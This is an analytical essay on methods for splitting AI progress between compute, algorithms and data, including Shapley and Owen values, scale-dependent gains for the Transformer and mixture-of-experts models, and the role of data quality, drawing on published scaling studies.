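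The tables could not have shown progress slowing, because both formulas assume a constant yearly rate. Under that assumption, the algorithmic share can fall only because compute or data grew more in the time available, or because the model was at a different point on the curve. GPT-2 came only about a year after the 2018 Transformer, but scale increased sharply. Gopher came two years after GPT-2, which leaves more time for the assumed progress, and the algorithmic share measured from the same 2018 Transformer rises from 4.9% to 12.8%. In vision, part of the credit that algorithms lost went to data, because BiT-L trained on many more images than AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, which used the same number.

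### The scale of the outcome

The axioms don't determine whether to divide accuracy, loss or some other measure. Linearity applies when two outcomes are added together, but not when one outcome is transformed nonlinearly, such as by taking its logarithm.

Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The algorithmic share changed by no more than 1.4 points for any pair of models. It stayed at 70.6% for AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and fell from 24.9% to 24.0% for ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Two rows of the log-odds table add up to 98.6% and 103.1% rather than 100%, which rounding can't explain, but errors of that size would not alter the conclusion.

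In the worked example, algorithms also get 51% of the credit on both scales. But the range across single orders narrows from 34–69% in accuracy to 39–63% in log-odds. Because the Shapley value averages over orders, a factor's Shapley share can stay stable even when its first-in and last-in contributions change a good deal.

The result is much less stable for raw effective compute. As in the earlier two-factor example, the last large multiplier added gets nearly all the credit. Each of n such factors comes last in 1/n of the orders, so each gets about 1/n of the credit.

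### The grouping of factors

The 1/n pattern also means that compute's share depends on how finely someone divides everything else. Suppose that the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain in that example came from architecture, optimizers and data quality, with each supplying a factor of 28. Nothing about the history has changed, but there are now four factors instead of two. These are compute's Shapley shares under the two groupings:

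| Measure of progress | Algorithms as one factor | Algorithms as three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 50% | 26% |
| Reducible loss | 57% | 54% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 58% | 58% |

Someone could thus make compute look less important by subdividing algorithms further, as long as progress is measured in raw effective compute. Subdividing has a modest effect on the loss scale and none on the logarithmic scale, because the factors don't interact there.

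The usual fix is the Owen value. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), it differs from the Shapley value only in that it uses just the orders that keep the members of each group together. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the same procedure as two applications of the Shapley rule, first between groups and then within each group.

For compute and two algorithmic improvements, A and B, the Owen value keeps the four orders in which compute comes first or last and drops the two in which it comes between A and B. Each remaining order has a weight of 1/4, which matches the three-factor formula in *Why Groups Matter* (2024). With three algorithmic components, the same restriction brings compute's share of raw effective compute back to 50%. The components split the other half, getting about 17% each if their gains are equal.

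Analysts still have to choose the groups. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that for any given grouping, exactly one division among the groups satisfies versions of the four axioms. Since this is true of every grouping, the axioms don't determine which one to use. If data quality counts as a third group beside compute and algorithms, the Owen value gives compute about a third of raw effective compute instead of half. The Winter value extends the method to structures with more than two levels, such as a better tokenizer within data processing within algorithms, but analysts still have to choose the hierarchy first.

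The published studies group the factors differently. Erdil and Besiroglu start with three main factors, then subdivide algorithms. For AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, they credit 64.7% of the improvement to better use of compute and 5.9% to better use of data. Ho and colleagues start with four factors and measure the outcome as perplexity, not raw effective compute, so regrouping might not change the shares much, but the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable.

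### The starting and ending models

The choice of models affects the shares most visibly. In the vision table alone, they range from 25% to 71%. Part of this variation is real, because developers increased compute, data and algorithmic quality in different proportions in different periods, and a good method should reflect that.

But Shapley contributions also fail to add up across periods. Erdil and Besiroglu's table credits algorithms with 41% of the improvement from AlexNet to BiT-L. Suppose that we instead divide the improvement in two stages, with a stop at ResNeXt-101. Error falls by 17.6 points in the first stage, of which algorithms get 70.6%, and by 6.6 points in the second, of which they get 24.9%. Together that is 14.1 points out of 24.2, or 58%. (The 17.6 comes from subtracting the second stage from the whole. The table lists 24.0 for the first stage, which is inconsistent with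 its other rows, but using that figure would give a similar 61%.)

The two answers differ because the single comparison averages over combinations such as AlexNet's algorithms with BiT-L's compute, while the two-stage version uses only combinations within each stage. Adding more stops brings the calculation closer to the earlier method of dividing the credit in tiny steps, but which stops to use is another choice that the axioms don't settle.

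### Reporting the interactions, or restricting the orders

Climate modelers face the same difficulty when they change carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation together. Jansma separates two tasks that people often group under the word "attribution". Decomposition measures each separate effect and each interaction. Attribution then divides the interactions among the factors, which requires a rule such as the Shapley value.

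Jansma's example uses FaIR, a simplified climate model, with 14 factors that can each be present or absent. Running all 16,384 combinations under a high-emissions scenario gave 141.3 degree-years of warming above 2°C by 2100, a measure that combines how far and how long temperatures exceed the threshold. The effects of the 14 factors introduced alone add up to 108.9, so interactions account for 23% of the total. The Shapley value would divide that 23% among the factors without showing it separately. Carbon dioxide gets 126.8 degree-years and methane 17.5, which together exceed the total because some other factors reduce warming.

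An analyst of AI progress could publish a similar list. For the image classifier above, it would read +17.7 points for algorithms, +14.3 for compute, +2.3 for data, −8.6 for the overlap between algorithms and compute, and +0.5 for all other interactions. Readers could then apply their own rule. However, the list gets long, since n factors produce 2ⁿ − 1 terms, and it depends on the direction of comparison. If we start with the new classifier and revert one factor at a time, the separate losses are 9.0, 5.9 and 2.8 points, and the interactions are worth 8.5. Shapley contributions have the advantage that reversing the direction changes only their sign.

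*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) offers a compromise that reports interactions only up to a chosen size. If the report stops at pairs, each factor keeps its first-in contribution, each pair has its own entry, and the method distributes any larger interactions among the pairs. The entries still sum to the total. In the classifier example, the three-way interaction is only about a third of a point, so stopping at pairs would lose little.

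In experiments, the number of systems to train may decide the matter. A full list for ten components would require training 1,024 systems. By Jansma's count, following 20 random orders would require at most 182, and the estimated Shapley contributions would still add up exactly to the total gain. But the sampled orders generally aren't enough to recover every interaction.

Another alternative keeps the averaging but drops symmetry. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) let analysts weight some orders more than others, or exclude those that contradict a known causal sequence. The result still satisfies the other three axioms. They tested this on a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Under the ordinary rule, sex received relatively little credit. When they introduced age, sex, native country and race before characteristics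 such as occupation and marital status, sex received the most. Sex helps predict those later characteristics, so when it comes before them, it gets credit for the information they share.

A causal or chronological order is natural for some parts of AI history. A refinement of the Transformer could not have come before the Transformer, so an analyst could exclude orders that reverse the two. Compute and algorithms have no such sequence because both improved throughout, yet the order chosen greatly affects how they split the credit. In the classifier example, compute gets 55% and algorithms get 35% if compute always comes first, but compute gets 22% and algorithms get 68% if algorithms always come first.

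Someone might justify putting compute first by arguing that larger budgets made new algorithms worthwhile, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest for much of the measured progress. This causal claim needs its own evidence. The software described in *shapr* (2025) likewise requires the user to supply the causal order. Frye and colleagues' method can also favor immediate causes over remote ones, so even an agreed causal diagram would not fully settle the weights.

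### Differences among models and changes over time

Mertens and colleagues apply the Shapley value to differences among models, defining v(S) as the proportion of variation in test scores that the regression explains with only the variables in S. Compute's share rises from 32% among all 809 models to 45% when the sample contains only the ten major developers. Lasting differences between developers, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, account for 14–34% depending on the sample, more than the 3–10% for shared algorithmic progress. The remaining 32–47% comes from differences among individual models that none of these variables explains.

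Correlation makes such shares hard to interpret. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give an example with two variables in which only the first affects the outcome. If their correlation is ρ, the second still gets a Shapley share of ρ²/2, or 32% when ρ is 0.8. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, because the second variable helps predict the outcome when the first is unknown. A developer can therefore get credit for "secret sauce" partly because its name indicates a large compute budget, and compute can get credit for the skill of the companies that buy the most. Cho and Joseph prefer a proportional rule that gives the inactive variable no share in this case, although it no longer divides interactions equally.

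Even when compute and algorithms are uncorrelated, a factor's share of the variation among models can differ from its share of progress over time. Suppose laboratories released two models in 2022, one with 100 times the compute of the other, and two more in 2024 with the same two budgets. Between those years, algorithms became ten times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of the variation among the four models and algorithms for 20%. But compute budgets did not change between the two years, so algorithms account for all of the progress.

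The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows how far the two kinds of share can diverge in practice. They also used it to divide the improvement in the best score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The terms simply add up in log-odds, so the order does not matter and they needed no Shapley value:

| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
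| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for 116% of this improvement but 32% of the variation among models. The figure exceeds 100% because GPT-4.5 did worse relative to the regression's prediction for an OpenAI model of its size and date than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's other models. Shared algorithmic progress accounts for 28% of the improvement and at most 10% of the variation. Compute varied 1,321-fold between the sample's 5th and 95th percentiles, so a 7.5-fold gain common to all developers explains little of the variation among models.

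MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) presents the study's better-known figure of 80–90% as the part of frontier performance that scale alone explains. That figure is a share of one model's level of performance, rather than of an improvement. Such a share depends on where zero is set for each component, and the logarithm of compute has no natural zero.

The frontier result also depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Across all 809 models, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger models from major developers, the slope was 0.47. With that slope, the nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would account for roughly 70% of the improvement instead of 116%. Shared algorithmic progress would account for about 30%, with an implied gain of about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Neither version is precise,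 because the smaller sample has only 61 models and the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates. Compute accounts for the largest share of the improvement in both versions, but it accounts for all of it only in the version with all 809 models.

Choosing small models as the endpoints makes compute's contribution negative. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6%, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with about a fiftieth of the training compute. In log-odds, the reduction in compute lowered the score by 1.4, while shared progress raised it by 0.7 and the difference between developers raised it by 0.8. The total gain was only about 0.1, so compute's "share" would be around −1,400%. Each contribution is easy to understand in log-odds, but percentages of such a small total are useless.

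## What if an algorithm's benefit grows with compute?

The regressions by Ho and colleagues and by Mertens and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress multiplies compute by the same factor for small and large models. Some improvements seem to work this way. But the gain from scale-dependent innovations, which Sanderson and colleagues call compute-dependent, varies with compute, so a single figure for it is meaningless without a stated compute budget.

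### From a number to a curve

Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C, then f(C) is the gain at budget C.

Two scaling laws are enough to derive this function. Suppose that reducible loss is a·C^(−α) under the old algorithm and b·C^(−β) under the new one. The new algorithm matches the old one when its own compute, C′, satisfies

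b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the new algorithm's loss falls more steeply and its gain keeps growing with compute. Even a small difference matters when compute grows enough. With α = 0.09 and β = 0.10, the gain grows only as the 0.1 power of compute, but a million-fold increase in compute quadruples it.

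### The LSTM and the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of widths, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. They tuned each design with the same effort, then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

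| Design | Fitted reducible loss | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7·C^(−0.067) | 14% |
| 2017-style Transformer | 74.9·C^(−0.089) | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2·C^(−0.093) | 19% |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly lower, so most of the change in slope came with the switch to the Transformer rather than from later refinements. The difference of 0.004 between the two Transformers would make the modern version's advantage over the 2017 version grow about 1.8-fold between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Over the same range, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows at least 50-fold.

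The size of that advantage depends on whose budget we hold fixed. The following gains are arithmetic on the rounded coefficients above, so they are approximate:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget | Gain if this is the Transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 94 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

In the last row, a modern Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using only 3.6 × 10¹⁹, a 365-fold reduction. But an LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²², about 3,600 times as much. Both ratios come from the same two curves. The second is larger because it compares the designs at a lower loss, where the curves are further apart.

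Statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation. A price index with base-year weights takes the goods people bought in the first year and compares their cost at old and new prices. An index with end-year weights does the same with the goods people bought in the last year. Suppose computers have become much cheaper and food has not. The cost of the early basket falls a little because it contains few computers, while the cost of the late basket, which contains more of them, falls a lot.

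In AI training, the level of performance corresponds to the basket. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two indices, which would be about 1,150 here, but that is a convention for getting one number. For a practical question, the right number is usually one of the original two. Someone who wants to match the performance of a large LSTM can do it with 1/365 of the compute, while someone who wants the performance of a large Transformer without using one needs 3,600 times the compute.

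Under the fitted curves, compute's log share also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a modern Transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Physical compute grows 1.3 million-fold, but an LSTM would need 4.7 billion times the original budget to match the result. Compute's log share of that 4.7 billion-fold growth is 63% if the developer increases compute first and 88% if the developer adopts the Transformer first.

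Gundlach and colleagues point out that, because the Transformer's benefit grows with compute, developers with large budgets have gained much more from it than those with small ones. They also note that small experiments can fail to reveal an important invention, since an algorithm that improves faster with compute might even do worse than its rival at the scale of the test.

### How reliable is the difference in slope?

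Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond the range of their experiments. By the usual formula, their largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 65,000 times larger. The fit starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it covers little more than one order of magnitude in compute and is extrapolated over almost five more.

The experiments may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues kept it at one layer and only made it wider, whereas their Transformers became deeper as well. One layer did beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried, but depth might still help in much larger models. Training also propagated the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. On the other hand, both designs trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may be better suited to long passages.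 The experiments could therefore have either overstated or understated the Transformer's advantage.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that measured how loss falls with data rather than with compute. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference in slope between the LSTM and another recurrent network, and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids in translation. But in 2021, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds. Their result and the new experiments make a real difference in slope likely, though its size is much less certain than its direction.

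### Dividing a budget between model size and text

Another scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide training compute between model size and text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times.

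DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about as much compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced Kaplan's error to studying small models, leaving some parameters out of the count and using a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

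The gain from correcting the error depends on how far the old rule is from the best split, and that distance changes with the budget. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that the model-size and data terms in the scaling law have the same exponent, a, and are equal at the best split. If a developer makes the model r times too large and the text r times too short, reducible loss rises by a factor of

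(rᵃ + r⁻ᵃ)/2

The compute-equivalent gain from fixing the split is this factor raised to the power 2/a. With a = 0.3, which is close to the published Chinchilla exponents, the two rules give these results:

| Budget, relative to the point where the rules agree | How many times too large the model is | Gain from fixing the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
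| 1,000,000 | 24 | 14 |

At budgets below the point where the rules agree, the old rule makes the model too small, so switching to the new rule helps there too. The gain shrinks to nothing as budgets grow toward that point, then rises beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller calculation, with a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ho and colleagues had earlier calculated a two- to fourfold gain for frontier models.

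### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate how much algorithms improved between 2012 and 2023. They also included a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, taken from published comparisons, and a small factor for the newer Transformer parts they had tested by ablation.

| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM → 2017-style Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
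| Kaplan's split → Chinchilla's split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and newer Transformer parts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent steps thus account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The 352 has nothing to do with the 365 calculated above, which is for a modern Transformer with a well-split budget.)

The total of 3,360 is about a seventh of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could account for the difference. But the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' regression runs from hundreds to millions over nine years, so almost any total in the thousands would have been compatible with it. The experiments show that a few innovations could explain most of the measured progress, but not that they did.

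The total is also sensitive to small changes in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller and then 25% larger, while still passing the curve through the same point at 10¹⁶ FLOP. This changes an exponent by less than 0.01, yet the total ranges from 485 to 35,860.

The total also differs between versions of the study. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues give 6,930, about twice the total in the other version. The whole difference comes from the step to the Transformer, which contributes a factor of 725 instead of 352. The measured gaps between the LSTM and the modern Transformer are similar, at 6.3-fold and 26-fold at the two losses in the ICML version and 7.9-fold and 29-fold in the other. The ICML version has the larger total despite its smaller measured gaps because its gap widens slightly faster,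 and the extrapolation magnifies that difference.

The total also depends on which of the two budgets is used. Gundlach and colleagues appear to treat 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the Transformer's budget. In that case, the rounded curves give the 2017-style Transformer a gain over the LSTM of about 1,400, close to 352 × 3.7, which is about 1,300. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP were the LSTM's budget instead, the gain would be about 230 and the total about 600.

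### Progress compared with what?

A gain that depends on scale can keep growing even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except for their training budgets, which rise 4.2-fold a year. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against dense Transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token.

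Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% rate is how quickly a developer who still used LSTMs would fall behind, not how quickly current methods are improving. Forethought explains how a historian could confuse the two. If the reference algorithm is old, the growing advantage of a single invention can look like a steady supply of new inventions.

One remedy is to compare each innovation with the method it replaced, at the budgets of the time. In the version of the study that gives a total of 6,930, the step from the LSTM to the Transformer was worth about 91-fold at 2017 budgets and 725-fold at 2023 budgets. A historian using this remedy would credit the Transformer with the 91-fold gain and attribute the further eightfold gain to increased compute. That is reasonable for measuring the pace of invention but misleading as an account of what the Transformer made possible,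 since an LSTM could not have produced the eightfold gain with any amount of compute available in 2023.

### How good does the model have to be?

Choosing a level of performance also determines where on the gain curve the benefit is measured. On the rounded curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, halving the target reducible loss multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 18.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks progress in image classification by the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later networks and counted the operations each had used when it first reached that accuracy. By 2019, the compute required had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.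 Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier record holder, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes, making it 4.3 times as efficient overall.

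Fixing the target accuracy removes the need for a regression, but the measured gain still depends on choices about training, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge about their 44-fold figure. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its creators had stopped there. For all the later networks, Hernandez and Brown also replaced sudden drops in the learning rate with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

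They also tried a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network. The compute needed to reach it fell 10-fold over a shorter period, which they describe as a similar rate of progress. This is some evidence that the measured rate depends little on which of the two targets is used.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This multiplies a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by a 25-fold gain from algorithms, measured as the reduction in compute that the best network of 2018 needed to match AlexNet's performance. Multiplying the two assumes that a saving measured on a small task also applies to the largest training runs. The estimate is too low if the gain grew with compute, and too high if it shrank.

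Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate their objection to single thresholds by calculating how often the required compute halved for each of several ImageNet accuracy targets, with networks allowed only one guess per image.

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
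| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The estimates differ modestly until the last row, and Erdil and Besiroglu's main formula may explain why that one is so extreme. Its coefficients cap accuracy at about 86% for a 2012 algorithm with a dataset of AlexNet's size, however much compute the developer uses. No finite amount of compute would get that algorithm to 88%, so a better algorithm that reaches 88% has an infinite compute-equivalent gain. Near such a cap, compute-equivalent gain is no longer a useful measure, because more compute can't fix the old method's problem.

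The threshold does not explain every disagreement. At AlexNet's accuracy, about 63% with one guess, Erdil and Besiroglu's table implies a halving time of nearly 8 months, but Hernandez and Brown found 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that retraining old networks with modern software gives those networks some of the benefits of later progress, which would make the measured rate of progress too low.

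### How much credit does the Transformer get?

The choice of budget and reference algorithm helps explain why estimates of the Transformer's contribution are so far apart:

| Source | Comparison | Gain | Log share of all algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 translation network → 2017 Transformer | 61 | not given |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Published results at about 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20–50 | not given |
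| Ho and colleagues | Other designs → Transformer at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 | about 20% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM → 2017-style Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 | 72% |

Gundlach and colleagues also attribute an estimate of 60 for the Transformer to Ho and colleagues. This seems to be a mistake, because Ho and colleagues mention a gain of about that size only when citing Hernandez and Brown's result for translation.

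The two log shares have different denominators, the logarithm of 22,000 in one study and the logarithm of 3,360 in the other, but this explains little of the gap between them. A gain of 352 would still be a 59% share if the total were 22,000, and a gain of 7.2 would be only 24% if the total were 3,360.

The main reason for the gap is how each study models the Transformer's effect on loss. Ho and colleagues' formula multiplies every Transformer's loss by the same constant, which they found lowers it by 4.6%. In their fit, achieving the same reduction by adding compute takes about seven times as much compute. The formula gives Transformers and LSTMs the same exponents, so the gain can hardly grow with scale, and it rises only from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues let the exponents differ, and on their rounded curves, a modern Transformer's gain at 10²⁵ FLOP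 would be about 47,000-fold. At the same budget, the two methods therefore disagree even more than the table suggests.

Neither result is a good measurement of the Transformer's value at the frontier. Ho and colleagues studied real models of widely varying sizes, but assumed a nearly constant gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption, but only in tiny models. The true gain at 10²² FLOP is probably more than 7, because the experiments already show a 29-fold gap at the lower of their two losses. Whether it is 100 or 1,000 depends on an extrapolation that no one has checked, and checking it would take a lot of compute on an obsolete design.

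Part of the Transformer's value may also be counted as compute in every study. Its parallel training makes it practical to use very large numbers of chips. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could be too low for this reason. If developers could not have trained LSTMs with 10²⁵ FLOP in a reasonable time, the Transformer deserves some credit for the growth in compute itself, and no compute-equivalent gain includes that credit.

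### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat the twofold gain from these models as constant, although they allow that newer designs might benefit more from scale.

More recent experiments suggest that the gain does grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) presents a scaling law for how many times more compute a dense model needs than a mixture-of-experts model to reach the same performance. This ratio rises as a smaller fraction of the model is active for each token, and the effect is stronger at larger compute budgets. For a design with 3.1% of the model active and finely divided experts, the law predicts a ratio of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP. This prediction is more credible because the law was accurate for test models with larger gains than any used to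 fit it.

Forethought cites a second study, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, in which the gain also grows with compute but is already about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In the first study, the gain is only 7 at a budget a hundred times larger, so the two can't be measuring the same curve. Differences between the designs and between the dense models used for comparison may explain the discrepancy, but until someone resolves it, neither number is a safe basis for extrapolation.

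There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the gain grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones when model size means the number of active parameters. In this theory, adding experts can mainly change the constants in the scaling law. If only the constants change, a design has the same gain at every budget. Developers could still see a growing gain if they moved to sparser designs as their budgets increased, but it would come from a series of changes to the algorithm rather than from one change becoming more valuable. *Towards Greater Leverage*, by contrast, includes a separate term for compute, so the gain grows even if the design stays the same.

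In the reconstruction of progress up to 2023, replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. This revision would be generous, because the factor of 7 applies to a sparser design than was typical of the period. The more important effect is on the growth rate against dense Transformers, which is zero only because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain. If the gain grows with compute, even an unchanged mixture-of-experts design improves year by year relative to dense models.

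### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. This single figure doesn't show how the benefit changes with compute, and it leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions.

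Forethought argues that the benefit of this training probably grows with scale, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and a larger one once in 20. With 64 attempts per problem, the small model finds a correct answer to 0.6% of the problems and the larger one to 96%, so the same algorithm gives the small model almost nothing to learn from. Forethought also reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

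This is suggestive, but no one has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, as they have for pretraining. Such a curve would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and several other stages, so its effect depends on how developers carried out those stages. The most important benefit may also be better performance on problems unlike those in the training set, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that.

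## How much of algorithmic progress was better data?

Cleaner training text and a better learning algorithm can have exactly the same effect on a scaling law. Let q be the quality of the text and e the efficiency with which the algorithm learns from it, both set to 1 for some old system. The law then becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(q·e·D)^β

The loss depends on the usefulness of each token, q, and the efficiency of the algorithm, e, only through their product. If q·e has quadrupled, the text may have become four times as useful per token, the algorithm may have become four times as efficient, or each may have doubled. A regression on published models can at best estimate the product, because developers usually change the recipe and the dataset together. Separating the two requires training models with the same recipe on different datasets.

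### Where data ends and algorithms begin

A filter for web pages is an algorithm, and researchers develop filters much as they develop optimizers. One workable convention is to count a change as data if it alters the text a model trains on, and as an algorithm if it alters how the model processes or learns from that text. Filtering, removing duplicates and choosing the mix of sources then count as data, while architectures and optimizers count as algorithms. Tokenizers are hard to place because they split the same text into different pieces without changing the text itself. Reinforcement learning falls on both sides because it needs both a training method and a supply of tasks with checkable answers.

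Training on text produced by other models also makes it harder to separate the contributions of data and compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train, but BERT had to be trained first, so the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training would suggest a 33-fold gain from better training material. Studies of algorithmic progress usually count only the small model's training, so they can record a large model's compute as a gain in efficiency.

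Loss is a poor way to compare datasets. If each model is tested on text from its own dataset, the lowest achievable loss differs because some text is more predictable. A model trained and tested on thousands of near-identical product pages would reach a very low loss without learning much. Testing all the models on one shared text gives an advantage to the dataset that most resembles it. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they cite this problem as one reason such comparisons are hard. The usual alternative is to score models on questions, which adds noise and makes the result depend on which questions are chosen.

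### An argument from experience

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, argues that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Millidge bases this on experience in the field, presents no detailed evidence, and concedes that the argument is "theoretically just vibes".

According to Millidge, developers in 2022–2024 mostly enlarged their models and datasets and improved the quality of the data, while architectures and training methods hardly changed. Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has a practically identical architecture and training setup but performs vastly worse. Millidge credits the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger training dataset, which is also much closer to the tasks people care about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts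 of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay heavily for such material. Millidge puts the revenue of two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because a larger dataset also takes more compute to train on. It's also unclear how much of the difference counts as progress. Millidge likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam, and suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people want that knowledge, but it would help a model predict ordinary web text. Drilling for tests therefore can't explain much of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss on ordinary text. It could explain more of the faster estimates from 2025, which use test scores.

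Anson Ho, in a post for Epoch AI, thinks most of the gain could come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain per year would imply about a million-fold improvement in efficiency, and their designs don't look different enough to account for it. Capabilities also improved over the most recent year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than do algorithms whose benefit depends on scale. But some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so Ho is not sure that data can account for that much of the gain. Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important.

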